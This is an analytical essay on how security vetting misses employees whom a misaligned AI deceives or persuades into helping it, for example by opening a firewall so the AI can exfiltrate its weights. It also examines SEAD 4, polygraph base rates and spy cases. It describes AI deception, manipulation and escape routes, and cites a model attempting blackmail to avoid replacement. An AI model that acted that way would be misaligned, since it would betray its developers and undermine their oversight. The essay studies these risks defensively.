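# Why loyalty vetting misses people who help a misaligned AI without knowing it, and which safeguards could catch them

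## What loyalty vetting looks for, and the helper it was not built to find

Loyalty vetting screens people for allegiance, honesty and reliability before or while they have access to something sensitive. Governments vet the people who handle their secrets, and many private employers run similar but lighter checks. The best-known scheme is the United States security clearance, for which officials judge applicants against a common set of guidelines. Vetting is part of personnel security, the wider practice of protecting an organisation from threats posed by insiders, who are people with authorised access to its systems, information or premises. Insiders can do more damage than most outsiders because they already have access, know how the place works and have their colleagues' trust.

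*I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025), a paper on what personnel security can teach people who work on AI, describes a widely accepted model of trustworthiness with four parts. A trustworthy person means well towards the organisation, behaves with integrity, is competent, and consistently does what they said they would do. Vetting in the narrow sense looks for these qualities before the employer grants any access. *We Need to Talk About the Insider Risk from AI* (2025), a commentary Martin and Mercer wrote for the British defence think tank RUSI, calls this a "pre-trust" measure and pairs it with "in-trust" measures such as continuous monitoring. Monitoring matters because most known insiders turned harmful only after they had joined. Martin and Mercer also acknowledge that much of personnel security rests on custom, with limited evidence behind it.

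The design still makes sense for the people its designers had in mind. Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026), in *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, give the example of Robert Hanssen, a senior FBI official who had legitimate access to counterintelligence secrets and shared them with a hostile state. Hanssen knew what he was doing. Someone in that position has contacts to hide and lies to keep straight, and often money to explain, so an investigator who looks hard enough has at least a chance. (Only a chance: some such insiders have hidden what they did for decades.)

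### Why a misaligned AI would need people

A misaligned AI pursues a goal its developers or users did not intend. The term does not imply malice. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi et al., 2025) explains how such a goal could arise and last. Training may never happen to select against it, or the system may learn to hide it so that training does not remove it. Almost any goal is easier to pursue without restrictions, so a misaligned system inside a company would have a reason to escape the company's controls. For instance, it might copy its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, to a server elsewhere.

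Software can do a lot of this unaided, but not all of it. Most AI systems still have little ability to act on physical objects, as the RUSI commentary notes, though robots are narrowing that gap. Someone has to sign the lease, plug in the machine or receive the parcel. Holden Karnofsky's 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* adds that human allies also bring a legal advantage, because if they rent the servers and buy the property, everything officially belongs to people and the authorities have a much harder time noticing that anything is wrong.

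An AI system inside an organisation usually lacks permission, which employees can help it get. They can raise its access privileges, give it a password or a confidential document, or speak up for it when managers decide how much freedom it should have. Dassanayake and colleagues point out that employees still make the final decisions wherever companies use these systems internally, which makes them worth influencing. *How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares an AI in this position to crime bosses who ran their empires from prison.

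Vetted staff already work with AI systems routinely. Pistillo and colleagues report that GenAI.mil, the United States military's AI platform, has passed 1.3 million users, and that AI models now run on classified networks alongside cleared personnel. This does not show that those models are misaligned, and Pistillo and colleagues caution that bad behaviour in a contrived test need not carry over into ordinary use. In mid-2025, Dassanayake and colleagues thought the systems of that time probably could not carry out an advanced manipulation attack. But in July 2026 an AI agent pressed a software maintainer to accept harmful code.

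### Three people in one office

Suppose an AI company uses an AI agent to draft messages and handle technical requests, and the agent is misaligned and trying to copy its weights to an outside server. It needs someone to open a connection through the company's firewall, and three people in the office have the access rights to do so.

Ana finds a request in her queue to connect a new backup supplier. It is under her manager's name, but the agent wrote it. She has handled a dozen like it this year, so she opens the connection. Ana is an *unwitting helper*, someone who advances the AI's aim without knowing it because they hold a false belief about the request or about who is behind it.

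Ben has worked with the agent every day for months and has come to think that it is a mind and that its restrictions make it suffer. The agent asks him openly, and he opens the connection. Ben is a *persuaded helper*, a person who knows they are acting for an AI and sincerely believes it is right.

Carla accepts money that she knows her employer would forbid her to take. She is a *witting accomplice*, someone who knowingly helps against their organisation's interest. Her motive is money, but others act out of grievance, fear or conviction.

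The firewall ends up with the same hole whichever of them helps. They differ only in what they knew and wanted, which is what vetting examines. An investigator might find Carla's debts beforehand or her payment afterwards. Ben is harder to catch because he is honest and solvent, but his loyalties have shifted, and he might well say so if a colleague asked. An investigator would find nothing on Ana, who could answer every question truthfully that same afternoon and keep her access.

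Vetting might still catch some unwitting helpers. Carl Shulman, a researcher who has thought at length about how AI systems might seize power, told Patel in *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)* (2023) that an AI with stolen funds could contact people electronically and hire them, criminals included, to do things "under false appearances". A criminal hired that way does not know that he works for an AI, but he does know that he is committing a crime, and vetting could in principle pick that up. An honest person who has been deceived is harder for vetting to catch.

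### How an AI could move them

Writing about AI risk has long included the fooled helper. In *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), Yudkowsky (2008) imagined an AI that pays, blackmails or fools somebody into doing laboratory work for it. Karnofsky's essay adds promises, possibly genuine ones, of better treatment for those who help early. The supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book adds that an AI could simply ask for help. It mentions the many users who demanded the return of ChatGPT-4o after OpenAI switched it off, although the model had only flattered them and had not tried to recruit them.

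Dassanayake and colleagues turned lists like these into a taxonomy with three categories. *Incentivisation* changes what is at stake for the target, so that doing what the AI wants becomes the rational choice. They call it inducement when the AI offers something and coercion when it threatens something. *Persuasion* uses argument and rhetoric to change the target's beliefs or values, so that the person acts of their own accord. Rational persuasion gives reasons that look valid, at least on the surface, while non-rational persuasion exploits social, emotional or cognitive biases. *Deception* gives the target a false belief that leads them to do what the AI wants. Explicit deception uses false statements, while implicit deception can use only true ones and leave out the evidence that would have changed the person's mind.

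Incentives tend to produce Carlas, persuasion Bens and deception Anas, but the authors expect real attempts to combine categories. For example, a blackmailer can forge the compromising material. The victim is then deceived about the threat but still knows that they are betraying their employer.

The most interesting mixed case in the paper develops slowly. An AI that a company uses for safety research earns a good reputation through useful work, then asks for wider access, arguing that this would speed up the research. Researchers who agree become advocates for it. This looks like persuasion, because they know the idea came from the AI and find the argument sound, but they are wrong about its purpose. They think they are making AI safer while they are dismantling the checks on the AI they work with. By the definitions used here, they are unwitting helpers, and they would be indignant if anyone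 suggested they were disloyal.

Dassanayake and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that its Claude Opus 4 model attempted blackmail in 84% of simulated scenarios in which it faced replacement. This is evidence against assuming that AI systems will use only quiet methods. But the simulations measured how often the model tried it, and they give little indication of whether blackmail would work on a real engineer, who could report it.

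### Would most help be unknowing?

The argument that a misaligned AI would deceive helpers rather than recruit them starts from what each approach reveals when it fails. A target who receives a bribe offer or an appeal to conscience learns that somebody wants a forbidden thing done, and can refuse and take the message to the security office. Ana wouldn't learn this from a false request for a backup connection. If she turns it down, she has only refused an odd request, and she may never think of it again.

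Deception also requires less from the target. Ben has to side with the AI and keep siding with it, possibly for months, while his colleagues argue with him. Carla has to be paid, and payments leave traces. Ana only has to believe that today's request is like yesterday's, and any employee could make that mistake. According to the RUSI commentary, "we are all susceptible" to social engineering, whereas Dassanayake and colleagues estimate that only a small fraction of employees might sell out their company's security for a large reward.

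An AI system deployed across a company talks to people at every level, does not tire, and can spread an attempt to get their help over many small exchanges. Much of what it sends will look just like the help people expect from it. The problem is worse in technical work, where few employees can check a specialist tool's output. Shulman imagines an extreme case in which whole countries build factories and robots with the help of AI systems that, unknown to anyone, have already escaped human control. Almost everyone involved would be an unwitting helper, and most would be proud of their work.

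Experiments give some support to the small-scale version. Dassanayake and colleagues cite tests by Phuong and colleagues (2024), who found manipulation and deception to be the most advanced of the dangerous capabilities they evaluated. Their tasks included getting a participant to click a suspicious link or run a piece of code. Dassanayake and colleagues also cite Schoenegger and colleagues (2025), who had AI and human persuaders try to steer people taking a multiple-choice quiz. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than the humans at steering quiz takers towards both right and wrong answers, even though everyone had a financial stake in the result. Those models are now old, and newer ones are unlikely to be worse at this. However, influencing someone's quiz answer is very different from getting them to change a firewall.

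The reply is that deception works only while the requested step looks innocent. Ana will connect a backup supplier if asked, but if she is asked to switch off the monitoring system and send the company's most valuable file to an unknown address, she will call her manager, however good the story. If so, an AI could collect any number of small favours from deceived people and still need someone like Ben or Carla for the decisive step. Dassanayake and colleagues seem to accept something like this. They propose future experiments in which the action the AI must obtain is neither "totally benign" nor "totally unthinkable", which implies that ordinary manipulation cannot get people to do some things.

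Coups offer a parallel. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report on how a small group might use AI to seize power, treats the need to win human supporters as an obstacle that AI could remove by replacing those people with systems loyal to the plotters. Plotters need willing supporters because a coup requires acts that people can recognise for what they are, such as driving a tank. On this view, grave acts have always needed a few people who understood them, so loyalty vetting is right to look for such people.

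The reply holds only where the person can see the harm, and that condition is narrower than it sounds. An AI can often split a large step into small ones and give them to several people. It can also hide a serious step behind an innocent purpose without splitting it. In the slow scenario above, the researchers end by giving the AI access to its own weights, which is about as serious as a request can get inside an AI company, because they believe they are commissioning a safety evaluation. Yudkowsky's laboratory helper would have seen nothing alarming either. But each extra step and each extra person adds a chance that someone will ask a question that exposes the deception.

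The claim that most help would be unknowing is an inference from incentives. It can't be settled by counting cases, because when Dassanayake and colleagues wrote, no one had tested whether a frontier system could pursue a misaligned aim by manipulating people in a realistic workplace. The inference seems good if "most" refers to the number of people and actions involved. It may or may not hold for the most dangerous single actions, so an organisation that dropped vetting because it misses unknowing helpers like Ana would make things easier for knowing ones like Carla.

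### A property of the person and a property of the request

The United States government's definition of insider threat, which Pistillo and colleagues quote, covers harm that an insider does "wittingly or unwittingly", so officials have long recognised that a loyal employee can do damage. But vetting assesses the person, so it cannot detect that a request is deceptive. Ana's honesty, finances and allegiance were the same on the day she opened the connection as on the day before, when she handled a genuine request in exactly the same way. The differences lay in who had written the message, whether its account of the backup supplier was true, and what the connection would do. Ana did not know any of these facts, so no interview with her could have revealed them. Stricter or more frequent screening would give more confidence in her loyalty but no information about the request.

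Vetting could do a little to screen out people who might help a misaligned AI without knowing it. Competence is one of the four qualities in Martin and Mercer's model, and people differ in how readily they believe a plausible message, so an employer could try to select people who are more suspicious. But an AI system that can write to everyone in the building needs only one person to believe it, and it can choose whom to ask and when.

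## The United States security clearance and what it cannot see

An employer who wanted to find out about Ana in advance could hardly do better than copy the United States security clearance, which has published criteria and decades of practice behind it. Someone who needs access to classified information fills in a long questionnaire about their life. Investigators check the answers and talk to people who know the applicant, and then an official, the adjudicator, decides. Adjudicators across the executive branch apply the same criteria, the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), usually known as SEAD 4. (The Security Executive Agent is the Director of National Intelligence under another title. According to the Department of Energy, he signed the directive in December 2016 and it took effect the following June.)

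SEAD 4 has thirteen guidelines, lettered A to M, each listing what may disqualify an applicant and what may mitigate the concern. Adjudicators weigh all the evidence together, good and bad, past and present, and resolve any doubt in favour of national security. Ana would very probably meet this demanding standard.

### What the thirteen guidelines would show about Ana

Guidelines A (allegiance to the United States), B (foreign influence), C (foreign preference) and L (outside activities) deal with divided loyalty. Under A, an adjudicator looks for involvement in espionage, sabotage or terrorism, or sympathy with people who engage in them. Guideline A states, "There is no positive test for allegiance, but there are negative indicators." Ana shows none of these indicators. Under C, the adjudicator looks for conduct that puts another country first, such as taking a post in its government. Under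 L, the adjudicator looks for outside work that conflicts with the job, such as work for a foreign company. Neither C nor L would reveal anything about Ana.

Guideline B comes closer because it covers foreign contacts through whom someone might be "manipulated or induced" to help. But adjudicators look for that danger in relatives abroad, foreign property and foreign business partners. That is sensible when the manipulator is a foreign intelligence service. An AI system inside Ana's own company doesn't need a foreign contact to manipulate her, since it can already write to her and can imitate her manager's writing.

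Guidelines D (sexual behaviour) and F (financial considerations) are largely about leverage. Adjudicators look for secrets that could expose the applicant to blackmail, and for debts, gambling or unexplained money that suggest someone could bribe them or already has. Vetting might find Carla this way. Guideline F could also help a little in identifying some people who will later be deceived, because a person short of money may be quicker to accept a fake job, and cleared Americans have written reports for a client that was not what it claimed to be. But Ana received no offer of money, only a routine ticket.

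Guidelines E (personal conduct) and J (criminal conduct) test honesty and respect for the law. E, the broadest of the thirteen guidelines, covers lies told during vetting, breaches of written promises to an employer, and conduct that leaves a person open to manipulation by a foreign intelligence service "or other individual or group". Ana tells the truth and has no criminal record. Her honesty might help the AI, because if a colleague asks about the new connection, she will sincerely repeat the false story and the colleague will have good reason to believe her.

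Adjudicators use Guidelines G (alcohol), H (drugs) and I (psychological conditions) to look for things that impair judgment. Someone who is often drunk at work is presumably easier to fool, so these guidelines may screen out a few unusually vulnerable people. They would not screen out a sober, healthy employee who believes a good forgery.

That leaves K (handling protected information) and M (use of information technology), which bear most directly on Ana's job. Under both, negligence counts against even a loyal employee, especially if lax habits persist after a manager has raised them. A review under K and M would reveal any history of clicking past warnings, but it would reveal nothing if Ana is careful and has never met a false request as convincing as this one.

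SEAD 4 makes allowances for people who do harm without meaning to. When adjudicators weigh an incident, they consider the person's motives and whether there was "knowledgeable participation". Under Guideline A, it helps an applicant if they did not know an organisation's unlawful aims and left on learning of them. Under Guidelines K and M, it helps if a breach was inadvertent and the person reported it promptly, though both also cover negligent conduct that damages national security. So if Ana's employer applied SEAD 4 to her after the event, she would have a good chance of keeping her access. That would be fair to her, but the company would be just as exposed to the next false request.

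### Continuous vetting and the duty to report

Until a few years ago, officials reinvestigated people with top secret clearances about every five years and people with secret clearances about every ten, so problems could go unnoticed for years. Continuous vetting has largely replaced that schedule. The government now runs automated checks of criminal, financial, terrorism and public records for as long as people hold their clearances. When a check turns up an arrest or a large unexplained deposit, an analyst confirms that it concerns the right person and then decides whether it needs a closer look.

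This closes much of the gap for people like Carla, whose circumstances change after they are hired. It does little to detect someone like Ana, because court files and credit reports don't show that a person has believed a false message.

Clearance holders must also report certain things themselves under a separate directive, SEAD 3, which is listed on the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Security Executive Agent* page. They must tell their agency about foreign travel, close and continuing relationships with foreign nationals, and contact with anyone they know or suspect to be working for a foreign intelligence service. They must also report attempts to get classified information out of them and some kinds of worrying behaviour by colleagues. Under Guideline B of SEAD 4, an undisclosed foreign association counts against a person, and promptly reporting an approach counts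 in their favour.

All of this relies on the employee noticing something to report. Ana saw a ticket from her manager about a supplier. Ben knew an AI system was asking him for something, but it was his employer's own software, and a rule about foreign contacts gives staff no reason to report an attachment to a work tool. An employer could also require staff to report any AI system that asks them for access, secrecy or a personal favour. That might catch an approach to Ben if it came early, while he still thought the rule was reasonable, but it would not catch the approach to Ana, because she did not know she was dealing with an AI.

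### Vetting reaches the AI companies

Private AI companies are not bound by SEAD 4 unless they do classified work, but the government has offered to help them screen staff. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (June 2026), President Trump gave several officials, including the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency, 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies" to protect the country's most advanced AI. The help could include sharing threat intelligence, securing data centres and "assisting with personnel vetting". Lawyers at the law firm Crowell & Moring, in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, read the effort as voluntary. The memorandum does not define the help with vetting, which could be anything from advice to checks against government files.

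The 120 days ran out in early October. That month Trump set up a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with the head of the government's personnel office among the vice chairs, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. Officials responsible for clearances and federal staffing therefore now help lead the government's AI work. But the force's reported tasks concern matters such as security breaches at laboratories, standards for advanced models and risks to infrastructure, and the article gives no indication that the government has begun to vet laboratory staff.

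The companies have moved faster. Huxiu's *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (2026), a Chinese-language article on the hunt for insider-threat specialists, cites figures from the hiring-data firm Revelio Labs showing that Anthropic's posts for such work rose from 9 in 2024 to 14 in 2025 and 33 in 2026, while OpenAI's rose from 9 to 22 in the last year. One OpenAI post, for a senior investigator, requires a US security clearance and at least eight years of relevant experience. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) also describes companies recruiting from the intelligence services. According to Huxiu, security specialists have suggested that AI companies look into employees' backgrounds, social lives and finances, and perhaps use polygraphs.

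Some of the tools that these investigators use could help catch Ana, though they are not really vetting. Software that flags unusual behaviour would probably miss her, because she routinely opens connections for suppliers. Software that checks for sensitive data leaving the company might catch the model's weights on their way out, regardless of who opened the connection or what they believed about it.

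### An engineer accused of planting a recorder

The clearest recent case for stricter vetting at AI companies comes from OpenAI. In October 2026 federal prosecutors charged one of its engineers, a 35-year-old Saudi national named Abdulrahman Alfozan, with secretly installing a recording device. He has pleaded not guilty, and the account below is what investigators allege.

AP's *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* reports that staff found the recorder on 30 September, wrapped in toilet paper and plugged into the back of a television. Footage from elsewhere in the office showed the engineer near the room, which he was not authorized to use, about half a dozen times. The company then installed a camera in the room, and the FBI says the camera recorded him entering and checking behind the television. He had worked at OpenAI since July 2025 and had searched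 internal systems for executives' calendars and meeting rooms, according to ANI's *Saudi National OpenAI engineer arrested for installing covert audio device*. ABC News' *OpenAI employee arrested for listening device communicated with Saudi royal, feds say* (2026) reports that agents arrested him on 9 October, days before he was due to fly one-way to Saudi Arabia.

According to a court filing, the engineer was in regular touch with a Saudi royal who tried to recruit him for a new AI venture (NDTV, *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*). Prosecutors also allege that a Saudi military official bought plane tickets for the engineer's wife and infant son (CBS News, *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office*, 2026). The defence lawyer told the court that the official is a relative by marriage and that the wife left because of a visa problem (ITHome, *OpenAI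 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*). The lawyer has also called the allegations "wholly out of character" and pointed out that the single charge concerns recording and does not mention trade secrets or acting for a foreign state (Mint, *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*). The complaint does not explain what the engineer would have done with any recordings.

If the allegations are true, an adjudicator would have had several grounds for concern under SEAD 4. The contact with the royal and the job offer fall under Guideline B, the searches and the visits to the room under Guideline K, and the broken promises to his employer under Guideline E. He would be someone's witting accomplice, or perhaps acting for himself. But he was discovered because someone looked behind a television, and it is much less clear that vetting would have stopped him in time. It is unclear from the published allegations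 when his contact with the royal began, and if it began after he was hired, a check in 2025 would have missed it.

A formal clearance requirement would have kept him out simply because only US citizens can ordinarily hold a clearance. But OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all employ large numbers of foreign nationals, and China supplies much of the world's top AI talent, according to Mint. An AI company that adopted the whole clearance system would lose many of its researchers, and the citizens who remained would be just as easy to deceive.

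An office manager could have plugged in the same recorder in the same room because a message, apparently from the IT department, asked her to fit a new part for video calls. She would not have searched for calendars or booked a flight, and she would have had every right to be in the room. Almost all the investigators' evidence against the engineer consists of traces that people leave when they act knowingly.

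### An engineer who spoke for a chatbot

Blake Lemoine is the best-known example of someone who took an AI system's side against his employer. As a software engineer at Google in 2021, he worked part of the time on testing whether LaMDA, a system for building chatbots, produced hateful or discriminatory language. He came to believe that it was sentient. In April 2022 he sent executives a document explaining why, and they investigated the claim and rejected it. Google had already put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality rules when The Washington Post told his story that June. He had spoken to a congressional committee's staff and published an edited transcript of his conversations with LaMDA. He told Wired that LaMDA had asked for a lawyer and that he had invited one to his house to talk to it. Google dismissed him in July.

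There is no evidence that LaMDA was pursuing a goal of its own, so Lemoine was not helping a misaligned AI. In other respects, he was a persuaded helper like Ben.

Lemoine's belief deserves a fair hearing, although his evidence was weak. A system trained on human writing will talk about its feelings whether or not it has any, and he acknowledged that his conclusion was partly religious. But nobody has an agreed test for consciousness in machines, and the philosopher David Chalmers argued in 2023 that the language models of the time were probably not conscious but that their successors might well be. Lemoine also said that LaMDA wanted modest things, such as for engineers to ask its consent before experimenting on it. If there was a fair chance that LaMDA could suffer, it was reasonable for somebody at Google to say so.

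Little in SEAD 4 would have applied to him before he acted. He was not working for a foreign country, and no one had paid or threatened him. He formed the belief on the job, through conversations with a system he was hired to test, so a pre-employment check could not have found it. Afterwards, an adjudicator could have cited his disclosure of proprietary information under Guidelines E and K, but would also have had to count in his favour that he went to his managers first and hid very little.

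A fourteenth guideline, on sympathy for AI systems, would not separate people who would break a rule for an AI from people who would only argue with their manager about it. An interviewer could have asked Lemoine whether he thought LaMDA had interests that Google was ignoring, and he would have said yes, but that answer would not have shown which group he belonged to. Other employees would also learn to keep quiet, and a company that may one day build something that can suffer has reason to want employees who speak up. Ana would pass this test too, because she has no particular feelings about AI.

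### The arithmetic of screening

Some agencies use the polygraph as part of the clearance process, and figures on its use show how little a screening test can reveal about people like Ana. An examiner asks questions while the machine records heart rate and other bodily signs, then infers from those signs whether the person is lying. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) reviewed the evidence and calculated what would happen if a hypothetical agency tested its 10,000 employees, 10 of them spies.

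The committee's example assumed that the test had an accuracy index of 0.90, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The committee expected real screening to be less accurate. The example also assumed that no spy used countermeasures (National Academies, 2002).

If examiners set the test to be sensitive, 8 of the 10 spies fail it, but so do 1,598 loyal employees, and investigators must look into 1,606 people to find 8 spies. If examiners set it to fail fewer loyal employees, only 39 of them fail, but the test catches only 2 spies and the other 8 go back to work. Because spies are rare, even a fairly small error rate among thousands of loyal employees produces far more failures than there are spies to catch.

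A likelihood ratio measures how strongly a failed test suggests that an employee is a spy. It is the share of spies who fail divided by the share of loyal staff who fail. At the sensitive setting this is 80% divided by 16%, or 5. Before the test, the odds that a given employee is a spy are 10 to 9,990, or about 1 to 1,000. A fail multiplies those odds by 5, to about 1 to 200. At the strict setting the ratio is about 51, so a fail raises the odds to roughly 1 to 20. Failing is therefore evidence of spying, but at either setting most people who fail are innocent.

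Suppose that an AI system will later deceive 100 of the 9,990 loyal employees, and that these 100 fail the test at the same rate as other loyal staff. Both assumptions are invented. The table gives expected values, so some are fractions of a person.

| Setting and result | Spies (10) | Loyal staff whom an AI will deceive (100) | Other loyal staff (9,890) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive: fail | 8 | 16 | 1,582 |
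| Sensitive: pass | 2 | 84 | 8,308 |
| Strict: fail | 2 | 0.4 | 38.6 |
| Strict: pass | 8 | 99.6 | 9,851.4 |

Among loyal staff, 1% will be deceived, whether they fail the sensitive test (16 of 1,598) or pass it (84 of 8,392). Those who will be deceived fail at the same 16% rate as those who won't, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and failing the test doesn't change the odds that a loyal employee will be deceived. If the agency dismissed all 1,606 people who failed, it would lose 16 future victims only because it had lost 16% of its staff, and replacing them with similar people would bring in about 16 more.

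The assumption of equal rates is natural for a lie detector, because someone who has not yet been deceived has nothing to lie about. It probably also holds after the deception. The National Research Council gives "Did you ever reveal classified information to an unauthorized person?" as an example of a screening question. A helper who sent a file to what she thought was her manager's account would answer no without lying, even though the answer would be false.

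In a real clearance, investigators also check finances, references and records, and SEAD 4 forbids officials from acting against someone solely because of an examiner's reading of the polygraph charts. A combination of tests can do better than any one of them. Suppose a second test, independent of the polygraph, also had a likelihood ratio of 5 for spies and the same error rate. About 6 spies and 256 loyal staff would fail both, so one in every 41 people who failed twice would be a spy, compared with one in 200 for the polygraph alone. But each test has a likelihood ratio of 1 for loyal people whom an AI will deceive, and multiplying ratios of 1 still gives 1. These people would remain 1% of the loyal staff who failed every test, however many such tests the agency added.

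The calculation changes if some part of vetting picks up a trait that makes people easier to deceive. Suppose 24 of the 100 fail the sensitive test instead of 16, which would be a strong result for a measure that nobody designed for this purpose. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, and a loyal employee who fails has a 1.5% chance of being deceived later, up from 1%. That increase might justify extra training, but no sensible employer would dismiss someone over it.

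### What vetting still does well

Vetting is still useful against the spies in the table. At the sensitive setting, the agency can find 8 of the 10 if it does the follow-up work. The National Research Council concluded that polygraphs were not accurate enough to rely on for screening staff, but thought they might still deter some people from spying or applying and get others to confess. Background checks can deter people in the same way.

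Insiders who knowingly do harm are already a danger at AI companies. In January 2026, according to NDTV, a federal jury convicted a former Google employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. A misaligned AI seeking an accomplice would look for the same sort of person as a foreign intelligence service would. Each such person whom vetting removes leaves the AI with fewer people it can bribe and makes its offer more likely to reach someone who will report it. Vetting helps most when the AI needs someone to take a step that nobody could take innocently.

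Reporting duties can help even against deception, if it is clumsy enough for someone to notice. OpenAI has given its staff a training scenario in which a spy at a playground, there with a child, makes friendly conversation and gradually asks about work. Mint reports that employees at Anthropic and Google have had similar warnings. An employee who answers the questions would be helping the spy without knowing it, but one who remembers the training and reports the conversation to the security office can protect anyone else the spy has approached.

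An AI that writes to many people also risks being reported. If it sends a suspicious request to 20 employees and each independently has a 10% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is about 88%. If the request is so ordinary that each employee has only a 1% chance of reporting it, the figure is about 18%. A reporting duty therefore makes mass attempts risky for the AI and gives it a reason to send fewer, more convincing forgeries. But staff have to know that they may report a request that merely seems odd, and that no one will hold it against them if it turns out to be genuine.

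Vetting can also make an organization overconfident. The National Research Council warned that overconfidence in the polygraph could lead agencies to relax their other precautions. An AI company that had just run background checks on its whole staff might well feel safer letting any one of them change the firewall alone. The checks would reduce the risk from Carla but not the risk of Ana acting on a false request.

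The most hopeful argument for vetting in Ana's case is that people who are careless with rules may also be easy to deceive. Guidelines K and M already screen for such carelessness, and it seems plausible that someone who ignores security procedures would also skip the phone call that would expose a forged message. But vetting also favours people who cooperate and do as they are told, and those people are the most likely to obey a false order from a manager. Experiments in which honest staff obeyed a false request are a better guide to which traits matter than the guidelines are. How much carefulness helps probably depends largely on what the rules require. If Ana's company requires her to ring her manager before opening any outside connection, a careful employee will make the call and may well discover the fraud. Without such a rule, she can follow every procedure and still let the AI out.

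## Cleared Americans who wrote reports for a fake consulting firm

Americans in sensitive government jobs have already done paid work without knowing who their client was. The man who hired them, a Singaporean named Jun Wei (Dickson) Yeo, pleaded guilty in July 2020 to acting in the United States as an illegal agent of Chinese intelligence. In the Justice Department's *Singaporean National Pleads Guilty to Acting in the United States*, John Demers, who ran the department's national security division, said that China used duplicity to get sensitive information from "unsuspecting Americans". An AI system could copy this method, although none took part in this case.

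### How Yeo found his writers

Yeo himself was first recruited by people who claimed to represent Chinese think tanks. They offered him money for political reports after he gave a talk in Beijing in 2015, when he was a doctoral student at the National University of Singapore. According to the Justice Department's *Statement of Offense*, whose facts Yeo accepted when he pleaded guilty, he came to understand that at least four of them were intelligence operatives. He refused to sign a contract with the Chinese army but kept working for the operatives. They wanted non-public information, which they called "scuttlebutt", at first about Southeast Asia and later about the United States.

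In 2018 one of the operatives told Yeo to create a fake consulting company and advertise jobs online. He gave it the name of a prominent American firm. ClearanceJobs (2020), a site for people with clearances, identifies the fake company as Resolute Consulting and describes a hastily built website where Yeo wrote that the firm began with a brainstorming session between people in Singapore and Shanghai. Yeo told investigators that he received more than 400 CVs, 90% of them from military and government personnel with clearances.

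He also looked for targets on a professional networking site, where an algorithm suggested new contacts almost every day. His handlers advised him to find out whether a target was unhappy at work, had money troubles or children to support, and got on well with Yeo. Clearance adjudicators look for some of the same weaknesses, but Yeo had the advantage that people confided in him.

Prosecutors describe three of his recruits without naming them. The first was a civilian who worked with the Air Force on the F-35B fighter and held a high-level clearance. He told Yeo that he was in financial trouble, wrote him a report and gave him information about the geopolitical effects of Japan buying the aircraft. The second, an Army officer at the Pentagon, had answered the job advertisement. Yeo met him several times in the United States, and the officer confided that his tours in Afghanistan had traumatised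 him. He wrote a report on how an American withdrawal from Afghanistan would affect China, for which Yeo paid at least $2,000. The third worked at the State Department, where he was dissatisfied and worried about money, and wrote about a serving member of the cabinet for $1,000 or $2,000. (Prosecutors confirm a clearance only for the first man, though the other two jobs would normally require one.)

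### What the writers knew

All three knew they were being paid to write reports for someone outside their agencies. Yeo told his recruits the clients were in Asia, and he mentioned Korea to the officer. He did not tell them that the reports went to the Chinese government.

The court documents record what Yeo told these men but contain much less about what they thought of it. A report on what China stood to gain or lose in Afghanistan could interest an investor in Seoul, but a suspicious person might have wondered whether it was for the Chinese government. Yeo also sent the officer's fee to the bank account of the officer's wife, an odd way to pay a consultant, and it is unclear which of the two men suggested it. The State Department employee told Yeo that he feared for his pension if his employer found out that he had provided information.

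So the three didn't know they were helping Chinese intelligence, but at least one knew his employer would object to what he was doing. Ana had nothing like that to hide. An investigator could discover a secret like his, so Yeo's case is weaker evidence than it first appears that vetting can't work against deception.

### Where a check might have raised a flag

The original background investigation could not have uncovered Yeo if the writer had not yet met him. It might have found debts, if they already existed, and two of the three men had money problems. But many cleared people have debts and never write for a stranger, so debts would have given an adjudicator reason for mild concern, but no reason to suspect a consultancy the man had not yet heard of. Holding combat trauma like the officer's against soldiers would mostly teach them to keep quiet about it.

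Answering the advertisement would not have triggered an alert either, because continuous vetting does not track job applications. The applicants also had little reason to report a contact with foreign intelligence, because Yeo had misled them about who his clients were.

The duty to report close and continuing relationships with foreign nationals looks more promising, because it applies even when the officer suspects nothing. The officer met Yeo repeatedly and trusted him enough to talk about Afghanistan. If he had reported the friendship and the work that came with it, a security officer could have called the American firm whose name Yeo had used and would probably have learned that nobody there had heard of him. But the officer must first decide that a pleasant business contact has become a close relationship, and that decision is easy to put off.

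A rule about outside work is easier to apply. In a notice to current and former officials, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center (NCSC) tells serving employees to declare all outside employment, "including gig work", and get permission first. Its *Online Targeting of Current & Former U.S. Government Employees* (2025) also advises them to have a security officer review the offer. An employee who is completely fooled can still follow this rule, because he knows he has been offered a job even if he is wrong about who is offering it. The rule would help much less with the State Department employee, who was afraid of being found out and would have had to disclose what he was hiding.

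Even if continuous vetting had covered these men when the money arrived, it would probably have missed a payment of $1,000 or $2,000 because the amount was too small to stand out. A check on the officer's own account would also have missed money that went to his wife.

One of the operatives wanted classified material from the officer and offered Yeo more money if he could make the officer a permanent source. Yeo flew to the United States in November 2019, planning to ask the officer for the material and reveal that he worked for the Chinese government. Law enforcement stopped Yeo at the airport and eventually arrested him, so the officer never got this last opportunity to report him. If Yeo had reached him, the officer would have known exactly what he had to report, but reporting it would have meant admitting that he had already taken money from Yeo.

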